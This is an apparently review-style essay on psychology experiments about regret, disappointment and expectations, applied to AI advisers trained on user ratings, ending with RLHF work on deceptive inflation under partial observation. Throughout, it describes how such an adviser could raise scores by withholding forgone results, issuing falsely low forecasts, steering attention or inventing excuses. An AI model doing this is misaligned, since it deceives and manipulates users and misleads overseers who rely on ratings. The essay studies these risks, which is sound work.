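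The comparison between the two lotteries is less controlled than the laboratory experiments, because nobody assigned people to one or the other and the lotteries differ in more than feedback. For example, neighbours share a postcode, so someone who doesn't play the postcode lottery may have to watch the people next door celebrate. People could therefore buy tickets to avoid envy as well as regret.

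The lottery also shows that an AI system's incentive depends on what the system is scored on. A seller gains if people who might not buy expect to find out what they missed, so a system scored on ticket sales would have a reason to publicise the winning postcodes. A system scored on how residents feel after the draw would instead have a reason to withhold the winning postcodes from residents who didn't play.

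### More risk without better choices

Earlier research on repeated gambles did not settle whether feedback makes people take more or less risk. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, tested this in seven new experiments with 540 people. In the first two, participants chose between a sure number of points and a gamble that paid 40 or 60 points with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and nothing otherwise. They faced each choice ten times in a row with feedback and ten times without. The gamble was worth more on average in half of the choices, and the sure option was worth more in the other half.

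Feedback made people gamble more. In the second experiment, it roughly doubled the odds that a person would take the gamble, so someone who would otherwise gamble half the time would do so about two-thirds of the time. But people didn't choose the option with the higher average more often overall. They chose it more often when it was the gamble and less often when it wasn't, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

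Expecting feedback was enough to make people gamble more, even before they had seen any results to learn from. Nasioulas and colleagues tested this by looking at when the increase began. In the first experiment, participants found out whether a set of ten choices would come with feedback only after making the first choice, and the increase appeared from the second choice on. In the second experiment, the researchers told them beforehand, and the increase appeared from the first choice.

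Regret doesn't easily explain why participants in these two experiments gambled more when feedback was on offer, because they saw only the result of the option they chose. Taking the sure points protected them from regret, so someone trying to avoid it should have gambled less. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity, since gambling was the only way to see how the gamble came out. They think anticipated regret mattered more in the experiments that revealed both results. So a change in choices when people expect feedback isn't enough to show that they fear regret.

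Feedback that causes regret can also make the next decision worse. The students studied by Marcatto and colleagues played a second round of blackjack in which they reached 18 again. Stopping was still the better choice, but 44% of the students who had seen the winning 2 after the first round drew another card, compared with 24% of those who had seen the losing 8. The more regret a student had reported, the more likely she was to draw.

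Regret could have this effect by making people avoid the particular action that went wrong, or by making them more afraid of future regret in general. Marcatto and colleagues tested both explanations on 80 new students, most of whom played the rigged blackjack round and then a different game. The new game had ten face-down cards, each worth €0.50 except for one that wiped out all winnings. Students who had regretted stopping in blackjack turned over more cards than the others, and 14 of the 25 continued until they lost everything. A general fear of regret should have made them stop early, so they seem to have avoided stopping because they had just lost by doing it. The groups were small and the game was again rigged, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

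These results complicate the claim that regret helps people learn. In the ultimatum-game experiment described earlier, people who learned that they had offered too much offered less the next time. Marcatto and colleagues note that the next offer went to a new opponent, who might have had a different minimum, and they count the change as possible evidence of a bad decision. Whether feedback on a forgone option helps depends on how relevant that result is to the next choice. An insurance customer who learns that the other plan would have saved her $2,100 may have found out something lasting about her medical costs, or only that she had an unlucky year. A score based on her feelings does not distinguish between these two cases.

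### Who would rather not know

Few experiments ask people directly whether they want to see a forgone result. Cerrone and colleagues did so in the online test of their theory. Each participant drew a ball from a virtual jar, and the ball went into a closed box. The participant could take a sure £3.50 or the value of the ball, which had a 20% chance of being worth £10 and was otherwise worth nothing. Of the 943 people who started, 827 took the sure sum. The 757 of them who reached the next stage decided whether to see the ball. Seeing it was free, but to avoid seeing it they had to copy out a password of 20 random characters, a chore meant to exclude people who didn't care either way.

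Of the 757 people, 110 (14.5%) did the tedious work of typing the password to avoid a result that could no longer affect the payment. Standard economic theory gives no reason to do this. The other 647 (85.5%) chose to look, so an adviser that hid the result would be withholding something most people wanted to know.

Neither figure measures how many people dislike regret. Cerrone and colleagues think that some of those who looked also expected to feel regret but were too curious to resist. At the end of the study, half of the people who had looked at their own ball said they wanted to know the age of a stranger they had been paired with, compared with a quarter of those who had avoided looking. The password probably also deterred people with only a mild wish not to know. On the other hand, just before the decision the researchers had asked everyone how they would feel if they discovered that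 the ball was worth £10, or nothing, which may have made regret more prominent in their minds than usual.

The odds also made looking attractive. Four times out of five, the ball was worth nothing and the person could be glad she had taken the £3.50. Suppose regret and rejoicing each grow in proportion to the gap between the two results. Before the two feelings are weighted, seeing the ball then brings an average regret of 20% of £6.50, or £1.30, and an average rejoicing of 80% of £3.50, or £2.80. If a person who doesn't look makes no comparison, she should look whenever rejoicing counts for at least 46% as much as regret. If she instead compares her £3.50 with the lottery's average of £2, she feels some rejoicing without looking, and she should look only if rejoicing counts for more than regret. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it shows that the same 85.5% could reflect a mild dislike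 of regret or none at all, depending on what people imagine when they don't know the result. An experiment in which the forgone option had probably done better would be a harder test, and closer to the cases in which an adviser has the most to hide.

In the last stage, each participant had a partner and could avoid seeing her own ball only if the partner also chose not to look. Of the people who had avoided the result before and completed this stage, 82 out of 107 chose to avoid it again. Those who expected their partner to look were much less likely to do so. Of the 71 people who had wanted to see their own ball but expected their partner not to look, 23 now chose not to look. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that they did this to avoid harming their partner. If so, some people will give up information they want in order to protect a stranger from regret, so people wouldn't always find it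 strange or sinister for an adviser to withhold a result for the same reason.

Cerrone and colleagues cite Van Dijk and Zeelenberg's 2007 paper, *When curiosity killed regret*, for the finding that curiosity and regret pull people in opposite directions, and add that curiosity may be stronger when little is at stake. Shani and Zeelenberg argued that regret itself can prompt people to look for information about what they missed. Someone who suspects that she chose badly may find wondering harder than knowing. In that case, hiding the result wouldn't end her regret, and she might look for the answer elsewhere.

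A user who asks for the result of the option she didn't choose may not be glad to learn it. If she finds that she missed a large gain, she may rate the adviser lower than if it had withheld the result. A system trained on such ratings would learn to withhold results that users ask for. To see how often this happens, researchers would need to randomly choose which of the people who ask for the result receive it, then compare the two groups' ratings.

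### From gambles to advice

The experiments on how anticipated regret affects choices depend on people knowing beforehand what they will learn. Users of an AI adviser usually won't know, and may not notice when a report leaves something out. An adviser scored on ratings after the decision gains by leaving out a result that would have lowered the rating, whether or not users anticipated what they would learn. The pen and lottery experiments are therefore closer to the problem, even though the experiments on anticipated regret have cleaner designs.

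Small gambles also make the forgone result unusually clear. A ball is worth £10 or nothing, and everyone agrees on what the other choice would have paid. After choosing a career or a medical treatment, a person can rarely find out what the alternative would have brought, so an adviser that reports on it has to estimate. The adviser could then lower her regret by understating how good the alternative would have been, which none of these experiments allowed.

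People may also learn about the option they didn't choose in other ways. Inman and Zeelenberg asked the students in their consumer study whether they expected more information on the options. The average answers were between five and eight on a ten-point scale, which the researchers take as a sign that people expect some feedback whether or not anyone promises it. In the worked example with plans A and B, hiding B's result changed the best recommendation only if the chance that the user would find out anyway was below one in seven. An adviser may often be unable to keep that chance so low when friends, reviews and advertisements report on the alternatives. It has more control over results that only it can see, such as what a different insurance plan would have paid for one customer's bills.

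The gamblers also chose for themselves, without a recommendation. In another of Inman and Zeelenberg's experiments, 149 students read stories in which a customer either stayed with a company or switched to another, and then had a bad experience. They rated the regret of switching at 7.5 out of 10 if the customer had been happy with the old company, but at 5.8 if she had already had trouble with it. A good reason for a choice seems to reduce regret when the choice goes wrong. If an AI system's recommendation gives users such a reason, those who follow it may feel less regret than the gamblers did, and the system would have less to gain by hiding anything from them. Users who rejected the recommendation and did badly might feel more regret than the gamblers.

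## Experiments on lowering expectations

Lowering users' expectations can raise a score based on their feelings only if people judge results partly against what they expected. Psychologists tested this first with gambles and later with more personal news.

### How surprise changes the feeling of a result

Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, measured how people feel about the results of gambles they did not choose. They showed 67 students in Berkeley pie charts, each with a spinning pointer that stopped on a result. The students rated each result from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). Their ratings of a $56.70 win averaged 36 when its probability was 94% and 46 when it was 9%. Ratings of a loss of the same amount averaged −35 when it was likely and −45 when it was unlikely. An unexpected win of $5.40 even felt better than an expected win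 of $9.70.

Decision affect theory explains these ratings by adding a comparison to the value of the result itself. For a gamble with two possible results,

feeling = u(result) + g(u(result) − u(other result)) × (1 − s).

Here u is utility, and s is the probability the person assigned to the result she got. The function g is positive if she got the better result and negative if she got the worse one. Multiplying by 1 − s gives the comparison more weight when the result was a surprise. If she was certain of the result, s = 1, so the comparison disappears and she feels only the result's own utility.

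A second experiment, with 47 people, included gambles in which both possible results were gains or both were losses. People rated an $8 loss at 3 (mildly pleasant) when they could have lost $32, and an $8 win at 0 when they could have won $32. The values of g that best fitted these two-result gambles were 29 for the better result and −41 for the worse one, so disappointment counted about 1.4 times as much as elation. Gambles with three possible results gave a ratio of nearly 1.9, while the first experiment's estimates give only 1.1 to 1.2.

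All of these ratios are below the 2.5 used in the earlier worked examples. An adviser gains less from an accurate forecast as the ratio gets closer to one, but a falsely low forecast would raise the score even at a ratio of one.

Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, thought the gambles were too artificial and ran three studies of more ordinary events. They also wanted to test a rival view, consistency theory, which holds that people dislike any surprise, even a pleasant one, because it shows they failed to predict the outcome.

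In the first study, 53 students read about a student who expected an A or a C in an exam and then received one of those grades, and they guessed how happy he would be. In the second, 24 students ranked four combinations of expected and actual pay rises. All of them ranked expecting $1,500 and getting $1,000 last, below expecting and getting $1,000, even though the actual rise is the same.

The third study measured real feelings. An experimenter in a white coat told 90 students about a made-up enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to severe disease of the pancreas. Half heard that people like them were at high risk, and half heard that their risk was low. Each student held a test strip under the tongue, waited, and opened an envelope with a good or bad result. The table gives the averages for the first and third studies.

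| | Good result, expected | Good result, unexpected | Bad result, expected | Bad result, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted happiness with the grade (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mood after the medical test (6 to 42) | 32.7 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 20.1 |

Pleasant surprises felt better than expected good news, which counts against consistency theory. The medical study is close to the case of an adviser, because someone with apparent authority set the expectation with a false statement. The warning of high risk improved mood by a little over 3 points, whatever the result. The result itself changed mood by nearly 13 points, so the warning had about a quarter of the effect.

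But Shepperd and McNulty measured mood only before the warning and after the result. The high-risk students spent more than five minutes in between expecting to learn that they had a dangerous condition, so the comparison leaves out any distress they felt during that time.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tracked feelings during the wait as well as after it. In their first experiment, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they reported how happy they were at that moment. This equation best explained their answers:

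happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum (Σ) runs over all choices j up to the current one, t. The terms have the following meanings:

- w₀ is the person's baseline mood.
- CR, the certain reward, is the amount she received if she took the certain option.
- EV, the expected value, is the average payoff of the gamble if she took that instead.
- RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's result minus its expected value.
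- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which gives older choices less influence. It averaged 0.61, so £1 received five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 received just now.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on the three kinds of event.

All three weights were positive on average. While the person waits for the result, each extra £1 of expected value adds w₂ to her happiness. When the result arrives, the same £1 lowers the prediction error, which subtracts w₃. Because w₃ was larger than w₂, expecting more makes her less happy overall, but only once she knows the result.

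Rutledge and colleagues apply this to an airline that announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay before a delay that turns out to last one hour. By their model, the average passenger would end up happier than if nothing had happened. If the alternative to six hours was no delay, passengers expect to lose three hours on average. With illustrative values of 1 for w₂ and 2 for w₃, the warning lowers their happiness by 3 while they wait. Learning that they will lose only one hour, two fewer than expected, then adds 4 and leaves them 1 above where they started. Without the warning, the one-hour delay would have left them 2 below. The warning would therefore appear harmful in a survey taken during the wait but successful in one taken afterwards. Rutledge and colleagues add that mentioning such a long delay could hurt the airline in other ways.

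In one variation, 21 people were not shown the results of half the gambles they chose. A higher expected value still made them happier. So if a user never finds out how an option turned out, lowering her expectations of it makes her less happy and has no later benefit.

The first group of participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A system would learn little from ratings like these about how much its users had gained overall.

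The equation explained about half of the variation in the first group's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), an independent replication, mostly confirmed the original results.

Which expectation matters may depend on the task. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people chose repeatedly between two racing cars and learned from experience how often each one won. Before each choice, they saw the prize for each car, which varied at random. Their happiness varied with how surprising a win or loss was, and much less with how the prize compared with its expected value. In a situation like this, an adviser would probably gain more by understating the chance of success than by understating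 what success is worth.

### People who lower their own expectations

People often prepare themselves for bad news without prompting. Students tend to overestimate their exam results at first and underestimate them as results day approaches. *Blessed are those who expect nothing* (Van Dijk, Zeelenberg and van der Pligt, 2003) tested when this happens by varying whether feedback on a test would come soon and whether it would be relevant to how participants saw themselves. Participants lowered their score estimates only when both were true.

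Consumers may do something similar. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, people who reacted more strongly when a product differed from what they expected also had lower expectations. The researchers interpreted the lower expectations as a strategy for being more satisfied later. Frequent past disappointments with products could also explain the result, by making people both expect less and react more strongly to the difference.

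Thinking about failure can be enough to make people lower their targets. Before an online investing exercise, 139 business students did two short tasks. One group had to find as many spelling mistakes as possible and then lead a cartoon mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The other group had to avoid missing any mistakes, and their maze had an owl watching the mouse. When asked what monthly return would satisfy them, the second group chose lower figures than the first. Their answers to later questions suggested that they did so partly to protect themselves from disappointment.

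If users already expect little just before an important result, an adviser has less room to lower their expectations further. It has more room when the result is distant or doesn't feel personal, because people are then less likely to have lowered their expectations already.

### When somebody else lowers them

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) changed what people expected of a chatbot without changing the chatbot. Their 260 participants read a short description comparing it to a kind of person, such as a toddler or a shrewd executive, then used it to plan a holiday. A hidden human operator wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

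When the description suggested low competence, participants rated the chatbot as more usable and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it. In a second study, the intention to adopt the chatbot fell rapidly as the description suggested more competence. A human wrote all the replies, so the chatbot performed at a human level under every description. Comparing it to a toddler therefore seriously understated what it could do, and this understatement raised its ratings.

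The same experiment found the opposite for warmth. Participants who expected a warm chatbot viewed it more positively and talked to it for longer. Khadpe and colleagues relate these results to two older theories of satisfaction. The competence result fits contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by its distance from their expectations, while the warmth result fits assimilation theory, which holds that people see an experience as closer to their expectations than it was.

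Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied a tool that searched emails for meeting requests and did make mistakes. They tested several ways of preparing people for these errors before first use, including an indicator of the tool's accuracy and an explanation with examples. These techniques significantly increased acceptance. Here the lower expectations were accurate, so a system that learned from acceptance would have a reason to admit its faults. But the chatbot experiment suggests that the same system might also gain by exaggerating them.

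Both experiments are older than today's chatbots. People who use an AI assistant every day can draw on their own experience, so a description or an accuracy figure may change their expectations less than it did in 2019 or 2020.

General advice to expect less seems less effective than a specific claim about someone's chances. In the undergraduate thesis *Don't Get Your Hopes Up*, Rivera (2021) advised some participants not to get their hopes up before they failed to win a gift card. These participants reported about as much disappointment as those who received no advice. Rivera acknowledges the study's limitations, and one null result can't show that such advice never works. In the medical study, by contrast, participants heard a specific claim about their own risk from someone who appeared to work for a hospital, and those in the high-risk group estimated a much higher chance of a bad result.

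### When low expectations raise a rating

A person who lowers her expectations may not judge the result by them. Cho and Johar (2011), in *Attaining Satisfaction*, asked whether an investor who picks a fund with modest returns will be satisfied when it performs as expected. They found that people with low goals can be less satisfied after reaching them, because they compare the result with the best they might have achieved.

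The investing exercise with the owl and the mouse tested a way to prevent this. After the students picked their stocks, the computer reported to each one a return almost exactly equal to the target they had set. Some students saw only the return, while others also saw a reminder of their target. The table gives their average disappointment on a nine-point scale.

| | Low target | High target |
|---|---|---|
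| Return only | 5.42 | 3.14 |
| Return and reminder of the target | 3.04 | 2.18 |

The students with low targets were more disappointed than those with high targets, but they had also received lower returns, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the target from that of the return. Comparing disappointment with and without a reminder of the target avoids this problem. Students with low targets were much less disappointed when reminded of them. The reminder seemed to help these students more than it helped those with high targets, though that difference could have been due to chance. An adviser that had given a low forecast would therefore have a reason to repeat it alongside the result.

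Low expectations can also lower a rating by making the experience itself seem worse. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after reading a negative one. Whether low expectations raise or lower a rating may depend on how easily people can check what they got. Winning $8 is the same whatever someone expected, and a holiday package either meets the requirements or doesn't. A chatbot's friendliness is more a matter of interpretation, so expectations can influence the judgement more. If this is right, an adviser would gain by understating a fund's return but not by telling people that they will find a film dull.

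In 1963, Carlsmith and Aronson asked people to predict whether a liquid would taste bitter or sweet. People who expected a bitter liquid and got a sweet one rated it as less sweet than people who had expected sweetness. This seems to show that people dislike even pleasant surprises, but Shepperd and McNulty point out that each wrong prediction cost participants a dollar, so every surprise came with a loss.

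The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research by Marshall and Brown in which students who expected to do badly, and did, tended to blame their lack of ability. Students who had expected to do well were less likely to blame a poor result on their ability. The magazine also mentions earlier evidence that pessimism makes people perform worse. An AI tutor that told its students to expect little of themselves could therefore harm their results as well as their confidence.

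Low expectations can also put users off AI tools. In a third study by Khadpe and colleagues, potential users preferred to try chatbots whose descriptions suggested more competence, but those descriptions led to worse ratings after use. Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, modeled a similar trade-off for a firm with a new product. In their model, promising more attracts first-time buyers but leaves them less satisfied when they decide whether to buy again.

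A low forecast is therefore most likely to raise a user's rating if she believes it, has it in mind when the result arrives, can easily judge the result's quality, and gives her rating only afterwards. An AI adviser that stays with her from the first question to the final survey could create most of these conditions. It could attract her with a confident description of itself, give a low forecast once she has committed to an option, and repeat that forecast when it reports the result. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

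## Experiments on what people compare their result with

In the formal argument, regret depended on the forgone option and disappointment on what the user expected, so a low forecast reduced only disappointment. Experiments with imagined investments suggest that a low forecast can reduce regret too. A person who did better than she expected may not also compare her result with the forgone option, even when she knows how that option turned out.

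### When a result beats expectations

*Investor regret* (Huang and Zeelenberg, 2012) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 72 business students in Taiwan imagined putting a million Taiwan dollars into one of two funds. A year later their fund had earned $100,000, and the other would have earned $200,000. Some students read that they had expected $50,000, some $150,000, and the rest read nothing about expectations. The second experiment replaced the gains with losses. In the fourth, a friend had bought the better fund, and the researchers divided the students into maximisers, who look for the best option, and satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. The table gives average regret on a seven-point scale.

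| | Better than expected | No expectation mentioned | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 2.92 | 4.46 | 3.96 |
| Losses | 4.13 | 5.05 | 5.43 |
| Friend's fund did better, satisficers | 2.86 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Friend's fund did better, maximisers | 4.43 | 4.47 | 4.35 |

People who beat a low expectation felt less regret than people with no expectation, except among maximisers. A high expectation made no significant difference. An adviser could therefore reduce regret by giving a low forecast instead of staying silent, and the same forecast would reduce disappointment. Maximisers felt about the same regret whatever they had expected, though each of their averages comes from only about 17 people.

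Only the third experiment varied how well the other fund had done. When students had expected more than they got, their regret was 4.04 if the other fund earned $200,000 and 5.08 if it earned $400,000. When they had expected less than they got, the figures were 3.69 and 3.73. An adviser who has given a low forecast may therefore have little to gain from hiding how well the alternative did. But how much a low expectation reduces regret is uncertain. The $200,000 condition repeated the first experiment, and the reduction was about a third of a point, compared with a full point the first time.

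All five experiments used imagined investments. Huang and Zeelenberg also cite an earlier survey of 227 stock investors, who felt more regret the further their returns fell below what they had expected. However, a survey can't show that the expectations caused the regret. Athletes seem to make the same comparison. Huang and Zeelenberg describe a study of the 2000 Olympics in which bronze medallists who hadn't expected a medal were happier than silver medallists who had expected gold.

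### Drawing attention to the alternative

In the fifth experiment, 159 Dutch students read about the two funds, and half of them then used that information to write down how much they had earned and how much more the other fund would have earned. On a scale from 0 to 10, this exercise raised regret from 4.03 to 5.65 among students who had beaten their expectations, and from 5.61 to 6.17 among those who had fallen short. Huang and Zeelenberg conclude that making the comparison removes the protection that a low expectation gives against regret. However, the difference between the two increases could have been due to chance, and the evidence that the exercise raised regret overall is stronger. The exercise had no significant effect on disappointment.

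An assistant could use this without hiding or misstating anything. Just before a satisfaction survey, it could ask the user how a fund's return compared with their forecast, and show the other fund's return further down the page.

How an assistant presents options before a choice may also matter. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues asked people to bet on one of 36 numbers and sometimes highlighted some as "hot". In an experiment with 98 people, those who lost to a highlighted number they hadn't picked reported about 4 points more regret, on a 100-point scale, than those who lost when no numbers were highlighted. Each extra highlighted number reduced regret by about half a point, so highlighting 16 numbers instead of 2 reduced it by about 7 points.

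The highlighted numbers also won more often than chance, especially when there were only a few, so people may have regretted ignoring a useful hint. But the pattern was similar when 48 people made their own shortlists, which Petrova and colleagues say were unrelated to where the prize was. If advice works the same way, an assistant could reduce later regret by presenting a strong runner-up among fifteen other options instead of alone. That would also make it harder for the user to notice the runner-up while she could still choose it.

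### How comparing affects the next choice

Seeing both results can change later decisions even when there is nothing to regret. Raeva, van Dijk and Zeelenberg (2011), in *How comparing decision outcomes affects subsequent decisions*, had students in Leiden choose between two doors, each equally likely to hide €1 or €10. Everyone won €1. The students then imagined reaching the end of a television game with two boxes left, one containing €100 and the other €1,000. They stated the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of the gamble, which was worth €550 on average. The last two rows cover students who skipped the choice between doors.

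| What happened first | Smallest amount accepted |
|---|---|
| The other door hid €10 | €423 |
| The other door also hid €1 | €455 |
| The other door stayed closed | €577 |
| There was only one door | €550 |
| Students received €1 without any doors | €544 |

Students who had seen behind both doors were willing to give up about €100 of the gamble's average value to avoid playing it. This was true even of those who had found €1 behind both, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Raeva and colleagues think the comparison put people in a frame of mind that carried over to the next decision. They interpret the lower amounts as a wish to avoid regret, because someone who gambles and loses can compare her €100 with both the €1,000 and the offer she refused. The lower amounts could also reflect ordinary caution, since the researchers didn't ask about regret and the second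 game was imaginary.

The two doors offered identical gambles, so the students in Leiden had no particular action to avoid the next time. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the behavior of the blackjack players described earlier, who took more risk after regretting a cautious choice.

These results give an adviser an honest reason to limit comparisons. An insurance customer who sees what the other plan would have cost every year might start paying too much for certainty, even if the two plans cost her the same. A rating taken just after each report wouldn't show this.

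### When revealing the alternative reduces regret

Hiding the forgone result can also backfire. *The One That Got Away* (Feiler and Müller-Trede, 2022) found in four studies that people were more likely to feel regret when they didn't see the result of the option they had almost chosen. *Researchers have identified a "hidden source of regret"* (Warren, 2022) describes the first two. In one, 800 people looked at nine blurred faces, shortlisted two and picked the one they expected to be more attractive. Everyone then saw the chosen face clearly, but only half saw the other shortlisted face. In the second, 599 people played a recruiter choosing among ten job candidates using imperfect scores. Half of them later learned the true ability of both the person they had hired and the runner-up.

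Options reach a shortlist partly because they are good and partly because they look better than they are. When the chosen option turns out worse than it looked, people don't correct their opinion of the runner-up in the same way. Müller-Trede (2022), in *When hiring, don’t regret the one that got away*, calls the result undue regret.

To see when revealing the result helps, suppose candidates' abilities average 50 and half of the variation in their scores is luck, so the best estimate of a candidate's ability is halfway between their score and 50. A recruiter hires a candidate who scored 82 over a runner-up who scored 80. The hired candidate's ability turns out to be 66, and the runner-up's is equally likely to be 75 or 55.

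| What the recruiter believes about the runner-up | Regret if the result stays hidden | Average regret if she learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is 80, as the score suggests | 14 | 4.5 |
| Ability is 65, after allowing for luck | 0 | 4.5 |

So revealing the forgone result lowers average regret when the loss a person imagines is larger than the average loss she would discover, and raises it when the imagined loss is smaller. In the earlier example with plans A and B, a user who took A had 50, and learning B's result brought an average regret of 35. Hiding B's result would increase her regret only if she believed B was worth more than 85, when it was actually worth 60 on average. Someone who believed that beforehand would have chosen B. Overestimating the other option matters most when the chosen one has disappointed, as with the hired candidate, and the person still believes her favorable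 first impression of the alternative.

This also helps explain why revealing the forgone result often increased regret in experiments with gambles. Those experiments usually offered two options with known odds, so participants had little room to overestimate the alternative. An adviser that already knows the forgone result can follow a simpler rule of revealing it whenever it is worse than the user imagines.

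Users don't always need the actual result to feel less regret. In the last of the four studies, described by Sanchez (2022) in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, researchers gave some of the 197 participants the best available estimate of the runner-up's ability, and those participants felt less regret than the others. An assistant could honestly reduce regret in the same way by explaining that the runner-up probably looked better than it was.

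In *Counterfactual-seeking*, Summerville found a similar benefit for satisfaction. In one experiment, 177 people chose a hotel for an imaginary beach holiday and read a mediocre review of it. Those who then read an equally mediocre review of another hotel became more satisfied with their own, and the others didn't. It made no significant difference whether they chose to read the second review or the researcher assigned it.

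In another of Summerville's experiments, students chose an imaginary university course and could then read a review of one they had turned down. Their dissatisfaction fell when the other course was equally good or somewhat worse, and it didn't rise significantly when the other course was better. However, the groups who learned that the other course was better were small, and the choice had no real consequences. In the pen experiment, where people kept the product, unfavourable reviews did lower satisfaction.

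### Telling people they never had a chance

An assistant can also change how a person remembers the odds. After a bad result, people sometimes decide that a better one was never likely. Tykocinski (2001) calls this retroactive pessimism in *I never had a chance* and suggests that it makes disappointment easier to bear. In one study, participants imagined a disappointing outcome and then judged how likely a better one had been. In another, Israelis rated each candidate's chances of becoming prime minister before and after an election.

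In decision affect theory, a bad result hurts less if it seemed likely, so coming to believe afterward that it was likely could help. If someone first thought the result was 50% likely, later comes to believe it was 90% likely, and feels accordingly, the weight on the comparison with a better result falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The evidence that people use retroactive pessimism to comfort themselves is mixed. Wann (2008) found the strongest retroactive pessimism among committed supporters of a losing team, but their level of disappointment didn't explain the effect. Pezzo and Beckstead, in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, asked 153 students to estimate the chances of 30 events in their own lives and later to recall those estimates. For events that happened, the students' memories shifted less towards "I knew it all along" when the event was bad. One possible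 reason is that a bad event someone could have foreseen is also one they could have avoided. People in these studies revised the odds themselves, so the studies don't show how well an assistant could persuade someone to revise them.

Suppose an assistant helped someone apply for a job, and after she was rejected it told her, "They had almost certainly picked an internal candidate before you applied." If the assistant has since learned that there was such a candidate, this is comforting and useful, because she needn't blame her application. If it told her the day before that she had a good chance, and has since learned only that she was rejected, it is probably inventing an excuse, and she might send the same weak application elsewhere. It would help to compare the explanation with the assistant's earlier forecast and check what new evidence it has.

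Such a sentence has to cover the forgone option too if it is to reduce regret. Telling the woman with the broken hip that her insurance plan was bound to cost her a lot might only make her wonder why she chose it. Krott and Oettingen (2018) mention that people can also cope by imagining alternatives that would have led to the same bad result. "You would have paid more than $5,000 with either plan" is true and might help her feel better. "It would have cost about the same either way" would be misleading, because the costs differed by $2,100. Even the true sentence could mislead her if the assistant used it to avoid giving the exact figure.

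### Giving people a reason for their choice

Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg proposed in 2002 that regret has two parts. One comes from a result that is worse than some standard, often the forgone option, and the other from self-blame for a choice that seems unjustified in hindsight. A good reason for the choice can therefore reduce regret even when the person knows the alternative did better. The story experiment on customers who switched companies fits this idea, since participants expected customers with a good reason to leave to feel less regret.

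For the woman choosing insurance, the sentence might be, "Given what you knew in January, the cheaper plan was a sensible choice." If she could have only heavy medical bills or none that year, her plan cost less on average unless the chance of heavy bills was above 53%. The sentence is therefore true if she was in good health, and it can keep her from blaming herself for bad luck.

But suppose she had told the assistant in January that she had an expensive operation booked for March. Recommending the cheaper plan would then have been a mistake, and the same sentence would hide it and make her more likely to trust the assistant when she next renews her insurance. A score based on her feelings could rise in both cases, so to tell them apart, an outsider would have to check the reason against what she and the assistant knew when she chose.

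Researchers could also check what the assistant tells users who were lucky. If it judges decisions by what people knew at the time, it should sometimes tell a user with a good result that she took a bad risk. If it excuses bad results on these grounds but never questions good ones, it is probably choosing its reasons for their effect on the user's mood.

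## Experiments that train AI systems on users' reactions

No published experiment seems to have trained an AI system on felt regret. Researchers have trained systems on ratings, simulated thumbs-up clicks and emoji reactions, and regret or disappointment could affect all three. These experiments are the closest available evidence on whether training teaches a system to control what users learn and expect.

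Several recent papers use regret to train or guide AI systems, but in a technical sense. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) presents a recommender that suggests an outing only if the user's expected regret is below a set limit. It uses full-information regret, including travel costs, so the recommender can't lower the user's expected regret by concealing a better restaurant. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) uses regret in the machine-learning sense, as a measure of what a model loses over a series of decisions. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), regret is the distance between what a model did and the best it could have done.

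Human raters can calculate regret instead of reporting a feeling. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to calculate regret as the best total score available before a move minus the best total still available after it. The raters then used this formula to compare paths in a delivery game.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often can't see everything an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF learns from such raters in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A rater compares two runs of a system after seeing only part of each, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened in each run and usually prefers the one she believes went better. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good each run looks to her. Training then searches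 for the policy, or rule for acting, whose runs look best on average.

Let J be the average true value of a policy and J_obs the average value it appears to have. The rater may overestimate some runs and underestimate others, so

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy:

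- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the rater and increases the average overestimate.
- Overjustification: the policy reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value.

Overjustification is less intuitive because it involves giving the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

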